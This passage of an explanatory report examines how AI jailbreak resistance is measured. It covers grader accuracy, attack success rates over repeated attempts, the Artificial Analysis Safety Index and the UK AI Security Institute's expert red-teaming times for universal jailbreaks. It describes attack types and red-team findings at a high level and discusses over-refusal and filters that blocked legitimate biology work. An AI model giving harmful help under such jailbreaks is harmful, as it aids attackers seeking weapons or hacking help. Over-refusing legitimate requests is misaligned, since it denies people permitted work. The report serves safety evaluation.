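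To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared the median human rating with the scores of several automated graders. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a grader scored answers above the human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average error is the average size of the difference between the two, whether the grader's score was too high or too low.

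| Grader | Bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by nearly half the scale. The HarmBench classifier, which other researchers released at about the same time, did almost as well as StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT was less accurate on the answers that matter most, those that people rated at least partly harmful. Its average error on these was 0.196, so its low overall error partly reflects how many answers were plainly harmless.

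Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the empty answers. They tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o using harmless general-knowledge questions. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful and GPT-4o's less accurate. Anthropic later saw a similar loss in answer quality when it tested jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.

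The StrongREJECT score still has weaknesses. A grader without expert knowledge may not notice that a convincing answer is wrong. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers wouldn't be dangerous. As a result, StrongREJECT doesn't test whether a model would give a would-be weapon maker help that is hard to find elsewhere. Zaremba and colleagues also complained that the grader may count information that a developer's rules allow toward the score.

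An attack's ranking can reverse depending on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The translation attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two graders and last under the third. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

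However, the trained classifier found no successes for an attack based on fictional stories, while Qwen3 found them on 37.3% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these answers, so they couldn't calculate how often each grader was wrong. Benchmark authors should check their grader against human judgements for each kind of attack, and again if they replace the grading model.

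### Attempts and requests

A model that gives harmful help on 1% of attempts may look safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. So the same model's attack success rate is 1% per attempt and about 63% per request after 100 attempts.

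The result depends heavily on assuming that every request is equally difficult. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 100 requests, and the model always helps with one of them and never with the other 99. The attack success rate is again 1% per attempt, but the share of requests with at least one successful attack is still 1% after 100 attempts on each. Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes, and a per-attempt average isn't enough to determine where.

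Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, without any jailbreak. In their main test, where the model answered each request once, the Qwen3 grader found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for 50% of requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Llama 2 is an old model and the sample is small, but the experiment used ordinary settings, and users can easily regenerate an answer.

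More attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 100 answers to each request will produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives harmful help. Searching for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate in the repeated-request experiment, because every request had at least one answer without a listed phrase. Some of the answers were incoherent.

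Unequal numbers of attempts can also decide which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues first compared two attacks on the Vicuna model, one that rewords requests and one that uses fictional stories. Rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and stories on 32%, but the rewording attack got up to 25 answers per request and the story attack got one. When they allowed each attack up to five answers, rewording fell to 16% and stories rose to 66%. They also let the rewording attack make fewer separate searches, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

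Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are flawed because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they define success, how many attempts they allow, how the success rate grows with more attempts and how the model responds to the same number of plain requests.

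The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, adds a third denominator, the number of attackers. It reports on a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Their attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. The red-teamers averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If everyone had made that many, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded, so skill and persistence evidently vary a great deal. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes ten messages adds one success in ten attempts to the reported rate, while one that takes a single message adds one success in one.

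### A perfect score

Suppose that a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. As calculated earlier, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so a patient attacker could still usually beat a model with a perfect score on 300 trials.

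Benchmark prompts are also rarely independent. If an evaluator makes 300 prompts by applying ten attack types to 30 requests, a model that recognises one attack type will probably refuse all 30 prompts that use it. If the results are only as informative as 30 independent trials, the upper bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, however many trials the evaluator runs.

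### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the Safety Index, a score intended to help buyers choose between models. The index, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), covers both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The launch chart showed 26 of 56 models.

The index combines five tests. Four are the company's versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

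*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the best documented of the public tests here, contains 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer, which are more specific than asking whether the answer is harmful overall. According to Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* page, the prompts cover weapons (including chemical and biological ones), political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. The page also provides a separate test with benign prompts. OR-Bench measures over-refusal. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models, groups it with XSTest as a complement to benchmarks of harmful requests.

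Artificial Analysis calculates the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, then combines them in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. It justifies this by the severity of the harms. A simple weighted mean would be

*S* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*

where *R* is the refusal rate, *C* is the compliance rate and *w* is the weight on refusals. The choice of *w* can decide which model ranks higher. In this invented example, model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 96%.

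| Weight on refusals (*w*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 0.80 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Model B scores higher when the weight is below two thirds, and model A scores higher when it is above. Neither ranking is more correct. A school that wants a homework assistant might reasonably prefer A, and a hospital whose staff ask alarming but legitimate questions might prefer B. With a weight of 0.8, a model that refused everything would score 80, which is poor but not obviously absurd. Buyers should therefore look at the two rates separately before the combined score.

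### Closed and open-weight models in one ranking

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers on its own computers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model. This is reasonable, because an attacker can't switch off a company's filter but can run an open-weight model without one.

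A closed model's score reflects both its trained refusals and any filter the service applies, while the score of an open-weight model tested without a filter reflects its refusals alone. A closed model with weak refusals and a strong filter could therefore outscore an open-weight model with better safety training. The ranking also doesn't show how an open-weight model would perform behind a company's own filter. In one respect, the test understates the risk from open-weight models, because a motivated attacker could retrain them to remove their refusals.

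Ubicloud, a cloud company, uses the opposite rule in its safety score. If a provider's filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, Ubicloud excludes the prompt from the score and reports it separately. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 45 of the other 60. Counting blocks as refusals gives a refusal rate of 85%. Ubicloud's rule gives 45 out of 60, or 75%.

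Ubicloud's rule measures the model's own behaviour more closely but introduces a different bias. A filter probably blocks the most obvious prompts, leaving the model with the harder ones. Without a filter, the same model might refuse 38 of the 40 obvious prompts as well as the 45 others, for a score of 83%. The rule would then score the same model lower when it was behind a filter. The fairest solution is to test the model with and without its filters, but outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to do that with a closed model.

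### Partners and missing harms

Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including the security company CrowdStrike, Gray Swan, Hugging Face and Scale, whose researchers wrote FORTRESS. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. The partners helped to identify which harms the index should cover first, and several of them, including Nvidia and Microsoft, have models of their own to sell. This is relevant to buyers, although it doesn't mean the scores are biased.

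The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that serve no legitimate purpose, with examples in hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement. It left out data privacy because it depends heavily on context, and postponed non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious use of tools by AI agents.

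Starting with clear cases makes grading easier and reduces disagreement, but it leaves out the requests developers find hardest. OpenAI designed safe completions for dual-use questions, and Anthropic had to loosen Fable 5's biology filters because they blocked so much legitimate work. An index of requests with no legitimate use can't show which company handles these harder cases best. A score based on refusals may also be hard to apply to a safe completion, which neither refuses a request nor fully complies with it.

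### Leaked and saturated tests

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. The model may then learn to refuse those requests without becoming better at refusing similar ones. Public over-refusal tests have the same problem, since a model can learn which of their alarming-sounding questions are safe to answer.

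Keeping prompts private helps stop developers from gaming a benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark prompts private, and Knight and colleagues have published only 500 of the 1,010 prompts in FORTRESS. A few weeks before the Safety Index came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in a different index, which tests how models make decisions, from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming. The Safety Index is more exposed to gaming because four of its five tests are public.

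With a private benchmark, though, outsiders have to trust that the prompts are sensible and the grader is accurate. Souly and colleagues could find the duplicate bomb questions in AdvBench because anyone could read it. FORTRESS's partly public set is a decent compromise, since a model that does much better on the public half than on the private half was probably trained on the public half.

A benchmark is saturated when most good models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab marks *HarmBench* as saturated across 81 models, and it also marks *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* as saturated. Artificial Analysis dropped a safety test called WildGuardTest from its decision index because of saturation. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so one different answer changes a model's score by a percentage point.

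The lab's HarmBench data come from a version that asks for harmful help directly. The original benchmark used 16 attack methods and a different grader. Models have mostly learned to refuse the direct requests, but these results don't show how they would do on the original test.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Models generally do worse when a safety test includes attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including some that generate images, and reports a substantial drop under adversarial evaluation.

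Even these tests use attacks chosen in advance. Developers can train a model to recognise any published attack type, and it will then get a high score. Real attackers adapt. Anthropic's filters did well in a static test, but participants in its public challenge later found a universal jailbreak.

Evaluators have tried to make benchmarks more like real attacks. Gray Swan collects new jailbreaks through public competitions, with more than $1 million in prizes so far, and uses them in its tests. It reports the chance that a single attempt will succeed.

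| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores are more informative than refusal rates on plain requests, because people developed the attacks by adapting them to real models. But the single-attempt measure doesn't account for repeated attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who tried 25 times to get help with chemical weapons would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 77% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The 30% figure would be too high if a few requests account for most of the failures, and too low if the attacker learns from each attempt.

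Benchmarks can also measure the attacker's effort. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost less than $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Cost and time are easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare them with what a criminal might be willing to spend. But both depend on the testers' skill, and someone may find a cheaper method soon afterwards.

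### Counting the answers a model could have given

A benchmark normally grades the answers that a model produces during testing. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring the probability of harmful answers that the model didn't produce. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model may refuse every time. A user whose service picks tokens partly at random could still get a harmful answer.

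For a prompt *x*, Kapoor and colleagues define the hidden risk as the total probability of all harmful continuations *y* up to a fixed length:

*H*(*x*) = Σ<sub>harmful *y*</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*)

In their illustration, the most likely continuation is a refusal, but harmful branches have a total probability of 0.28. A test that checks only one answer, generated with greedy decoding, would record the prompt as safe.

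There are far too many possible continuations to check them all, so the method builds a smaller tree by following at most the two most likely tokens from each point and stopping after eight tokens. This gives up to 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 continuations. A judge model labels each one as harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

The study tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first without attacks and then with 18 jailbreak templates. In the table, the attack success rate with templates is the share of requests for which any template produced a harmful answer at least once. The hidden risk with templates uses the worst template for each request.

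| Model | Success rate, no attack | Hidden risk, no attack | Success rate, 18 templates | Hidden risk, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

The ordinary success rate made all four models look equally safe without attacks and three of them equally unsafe with attacks. The new measure distinguished the models in both cases. Mistral had about 50 times as much hidden risk as the Qwen models on plain requests, but under attack it had slightly less than they did. Low hidden risk on plain requests therefore doesn't show that a model will resist jailbreaks.

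To check whether the measure predicts real answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template. Prompts with more hidden risk tended to produce more harmful answers, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). The measure was less reliable for picking the best of several candidate attacks. Attacks picked using the measure alone succeeded much less often than those picked by a judge that read the model's answers.

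The main weakness is the eight-token limit, which means the judge often has to guess from the first few words of an answer whether the rest would help an attacker. An answer can begin helpfully and turn out to be useless, so the method risks repeating the mistake that StrongREJECT corrected. For a reasoning model, the first eight tokens would usually belong to the chain of thought rather than the answer. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but outside testers may not be able to get from a closed one.

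Sampling many complete answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, also reveals harmful answers from models that initially refuse. This method works through an ordinary chat service and lets the grader read the whole answer, but it needs many samples to detect rare failures. Kapoor and colleagues' measure seems most useful to developers, who have access to the probabilities and could use it to choose which prompts to test further.

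### Cheap tests that catch mistakes

Benchmarks do some jobs better than expert red-teamers, despite their faults. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 StrongREJECT requests and grade the answers in about 15 minutes, for less than $1. Gray Swan has chemical and biological results for 54 models, and experts would find it difficult to cover that many if they spent weeks on each. A bad score is also strong evidence. If a model gives detailed harmful answers to old, public attacks, its safeguards are weak, and expert testing isn't needed to show this.

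Repeatability matters most when a developer changes a model, since Cao and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change how often it refuses. A developer can run a benchmark overnight after every training run, which wouldn't be practical with a hired red team. Using the same prompts, grader and settings each time also avoids many of the problems with comparing scores from different papers, because a grader that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict about both the old and new versions of the model.

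Suppose a model refused 306 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests last week and refuses 275 after an update. The drop of 31 is far too large to be due to chance. The developer can read the answers that changed, check whether they share a subject or attack type, and fix the model before releasing it.

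## Expert jailbreak tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation set up in 2023, tries to measure how long a skilled attacker would need to get past a model's refusals. Benchmarks can't measure this, although they can detect overnight that refusals have got worse. The institute's red team attacks a model together with its filters, and the main result is the amount of expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak.

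### Measuring effort instead of success

The institute sets a standard for how well a jailbreak must work and measures how long its testers take to find one that meets it, rather than how often fixed attacks succeed. The testers adapt their attacks to the system's responses.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks as reliably extracting harmful information that is nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. This standard excludes the empty answers that inflated scores on early benchmarks, and jailbreaks that get past the filters but make the model much less capable.

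The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model initially refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The red team then used its own software to send thousands of automated prompts, and the model eventually gave detailed instructions. A benchmark using only one attempt per question would have missed this failure because it would have recorded only the initial refusal.

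The testers often have more access than the public. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack others separately. The team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, so it could judge whether an answer was dangerous.

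The institute shares the jailbreaks it finds with the developer, which can then try to block them. A published result may therefore describe a system that the developer has since changed.

### The 40-fold difference

By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its best-known result compares two of these systems, which it calls Model A and Model B, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025.

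An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for Model A and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for Model B. Model A complied with 98% of harmful requests about biological misuse under its jailbreak, and Model B complied with 89% under its own.

The institute credits additional safeguards at several companies, including deliberative alignment, Constitutional Classifiers and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't show how much each safeguard contributed, because the institute didn't name the two models or report which safeguards each had.

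The increase from minutes to several hours applies only to "certain models and categories of harmful requests", according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute doesn't specify whether Model B was the successor to Model A or came from another company. The UK government announced the increase as occurring "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general trend.

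The difference is probably too large to be luck. Finding a jailbreak is partly a matter of chance, and a tester might have the right idea in the first hour or the tenth. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break and that a tester is equally likely to succeed in each minute of searching. The chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + *r*)

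With *r* = 42, this is about 2.3%. A twofold difference would occur a third of the time, so small differences between single tests mean very little. The calculation is only a rough guide, because testers learn as they go. The institute also chose this pair to illustrate progress, and a large difference is easier to find among many pairs.

Even for Model B, seven hours is less than a normal working day. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. That seems likely, but a determined group could find or hire someone with the skill.

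### Weaker protection elsewhere

Biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, so Model B's result doesn't show how well it resists requests about fraud or hacking. The institute made three other comparisons of expert time, again without naming the models.

| What differed | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
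| Type of request, for one model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

The second comparison is the most useful for interpreting the 40-fold figure. One model took 30 times as long to jailbreak for biological requests as for another kind, so its developer could truthfully call it hard to jailbreak in one domain even though it was easy to jailbreak in another. Coverage was uneven even within a domain, and the AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

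One reason is that companies build some filters for only one type of harm. Another is that some harmful subjects have fewer innocent uses, so a filter can block more without annoying many people. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. Its monitors flagged 94.8% of difficult biology examples but only 80.6% of difficult cybersecurity ones. The two sets may not have been equally hard.

The institute notes that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the attacker can communicate with it in ways a weaker monitor doesn't understand. In its experience, resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences.

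### The 2026 results

Most of the institute's newer published safeguard results are about hacking. They come from its own statements, press reports and developers' system cards, and they leave out many details needed to compare models.

The red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

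OpenAI had described GPT-5.5 as having its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The claim may well be true, since it only compares the model with OpenAI's earlier ones. The institute's test showed outsiders that these safeguards could still fail after less than a day of expert work.

The institute tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5 in June. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. SC Media reports that after about two days the institute had extended the method to harmful tasks in which the model used tools over several steps, but that it did not get Fable 5 to carry out long malicious tasks from start to finish.

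Anthropic concluded from its overall evidence that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This description fits the long tasks better than the single questions, which took the institute only a few hours. The institute cautioned that the time and effort it spent did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

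GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on long tasks. Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that expectation, because it could have accurately said only that it had mitigated the reported jailbreaks, which would have sounded much more reassuring.

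OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of the same model, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and further mitigations reduced this to 0%. The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, and the institute's testers kept finding others.

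Fable 5 may have been more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the institute completed long tasks only with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests don't establish this. OpenAI gave the institute extensive inside information and several rounds of testing, while the Fable 5 results were interim and came from a short testing window.

GPT-6 Astra's September system card has no comparable result. Its section on jailbreak red teaming covers work by OpenAI, SecureBio and four private companies, but not the institute. The private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get prohibited help while preserving the model's abilities. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and added mitigations for them. Astra probably resists jailbreaks better than Sol, given how much its other scores improved, but the institute's hours for the two models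 can't be compared.

### What the hours leave out

The hours depend heavily on who is testing. The same safeguard could take one person two hours and another two months.

The institute's testers are unusually skilled. By late 2025 they had spent two years attacking systems from most of the leading developers, so they could start with methods that had worked before. They may also get faster with practice, which would make newer safeguards look weaker than they are. If successive models each take about six hours to break, the safeguards may have improved as fast as the testers.

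Inside access also shortens the search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, the testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An outsider would see only a refusal or a stopped answer, and might lose their account after enough attempts. The institute's times could therefore greatly underestimate how long an ordinary user would need to find the same jailbreak. But a very large number of people can search, and for much longer than a government team with a few days before a launch.

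Automation makes it harder to count the hours an attack takes. If a tester spends one hour setting up a program that then searches for twelve hours overnight, the attack could be counted as taking one hour or thirteen. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published research on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools improve, attacks will depend less on a person's time and more on computing power.

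Computation is also an imperfect measure of testing, because a smaller number of GPU-hours could mean less testing or better testing. OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its automated red teaming of Astra, much less than the total for GPT-5.6. But the Astra figure excludes the computation used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers get more out of each GPU-hour.

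### Ten hours to find, five minutes to reuse

The largest omission is that only one person has to find a jailbreak. Suppose that an expert spends ten hours, or 600 minutes, developing a universal jailbreak and then posts it online. Anyone who reads the post can use it in five minutes. If *N* people use it, the average time per person is

*T* = 600/*N* + 5 minutes

If only the expert uses the jailbreak, the average time per person is 605 minutes. It falls to 65 minutes with 10 users and 11 minutes with 100. Everyone after the expert spends only five minutes and needs no particular skill, so a test that reported "ten hours" would greatly overstate the effort for them.

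This makes the difference between Models A and B look less impressive. The 10-minute attack on Model A used a publicly known vulnerability, while Model B required a new jailbreak. The institute was therefore comparing something close to the time needed to reuse a jailbreak with the time needed to discover one. If the jailbreak for Model B had leaked, the next attacker might also have needed only 10 minutes. Model B's developer had at least blocked the public attacks that the tester knew about. That is a real improvement, but not necessarily a 40-fold one against attackers who wait for an expert to share a method.

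How long a jailbreak stays useful then matters as much as how long it takes to find. Few people will benefit if the developer notices the post and blocks the method after an hour, but thousands might if the fix takes a month. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so a jailbreak for a downloaded copy keeps working. Evaluators could report the time to repair a jailbreak alongside the time to find it, and check whether a small change to the old method gets around the repair. The institute expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that this second check is important.

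### From a jailbreak to real harm

The institute warns that the compliance rates for Models A and B may not indicate risk, because they don't measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Even if a jailbreak produced correct instructions for growing a pathogen, a person would still need equipment, materials and a good deal of practical skill to carry out an attack.

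OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Needing a separate jailbreak for each one would quickly make the work impractical. This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks that keep working through long tasks, and it makes the GPT-5.6 results more serious than if the jailbreak had produced only one answer. OpenAI also thinks that the worst attacks, such as a multibillion-dollar theft from banks, would still require skills, money and hardware that most groups lack.

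The gap can also be smaller than it looks. Someone who already knows how to break into networks may need the model for only one difficult step, and a few hours spent on a jailbreak would add little to their work. Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to account for such differences by rating what an attacker gains, which the time spent on a jailbreak doesn't measure.

Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful. The AI Security Institute points out that building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities tend to spread to models with weaker protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this. In the meantime, defenders can use the same models to fix software or prepare for new threats. On this view, a safeguard only has to keep most attackers out long enough for the delay to be useful.

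### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The institute also tests what models can do when nothing stops them. These capability tests often get more attention than its jailbreak tests.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit a route through a simulated company network on their own. The institute built the network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and it had been through a security design review. Both Astra models succeeded, on what the institute calls its hardest simulation of this kind to date.

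The institute ran these tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, and it states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a simulated company network, but not that anyone with a subscription could get it to do so.

Testers are still right to switch off the safeguards when measuring a model's capabilities, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. The results also indicate how much damage could result if the safeguards failed, and therefore how strong the safeguards need to be.

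GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the few models with published results from both capability and safeguard tests. In a capability test, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone directed it to and it already had access. In the safeguard tests, the institute repeatedly found jailbreaks that seemed to preserve the model's hacking ability. Before OpenAI blocked them, an attacker with one of these jailbreaks could probably have used much of the ability measured in the capability test. The December report covers only capability, so a company can't use it to estimate how much effort an attacker would need to attack its network with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

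## The outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release

In the three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risk, tested what the model could do without safeguards and how well its safeguards worked. It switched different safeguards on and off and found a large gap in the model's own refusals. OpenAI's own published jailbreak results improved sharply with GPT-6 Astra in September and slipped with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

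### OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the September launch described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including across longer trajectories". A trajectory is everything a model writes and does during a task. OpenAI based the claim on static tests, multi-turn tests and red teaming by people inside and outside the company. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked.

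The static test is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Refusals of the biology prompts rose from 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports a smaller rise on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 59% to 91.5%, so the model itself still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

Half of the biology prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra failed on 1.8% of all the biology prompts, so even if every failure came from that attacker, Astra would have refused 96.4% of that attacker's prompts. It had therefore learned more than the habits of the attackers it trained against. But the prompts targeted older GPT models, so they probably suited those models' weaknesses better than Astra's.

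In the multi-turn test, attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. A grader judges whether each response could meaningfully help with the harmful request. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

This measure magnifies small differences. Two models that withstand 98% and 99% of independent attempts look similar after one attempt, but the first has a 13% chance of withstanding all of 100 attempts and the second has a 37% chance. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models on this measure too, against attackers that were "quite different" from those in its training. This result is better evidence than the static score because an attacker that adapts can look for weaknesses specific to Astra.

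Both tests leave out OpenAI's production filters, so a model can score low even if the product is well defended. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only a tenth of the static biology jailbreaks, yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July, reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated cost of $14,000. The filters presumably account for much of that difference. They were less effective against the UK government's testers, who had inside information and found universal jailbreaks for hacking within hours.

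### The regression in GPT-6.2

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra together with a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company disclosed that it had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and had then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomed the plain disclosure and noted that the adjustment only partly made up for the loss. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who had reviewed deliberative alignment two years earlier.)

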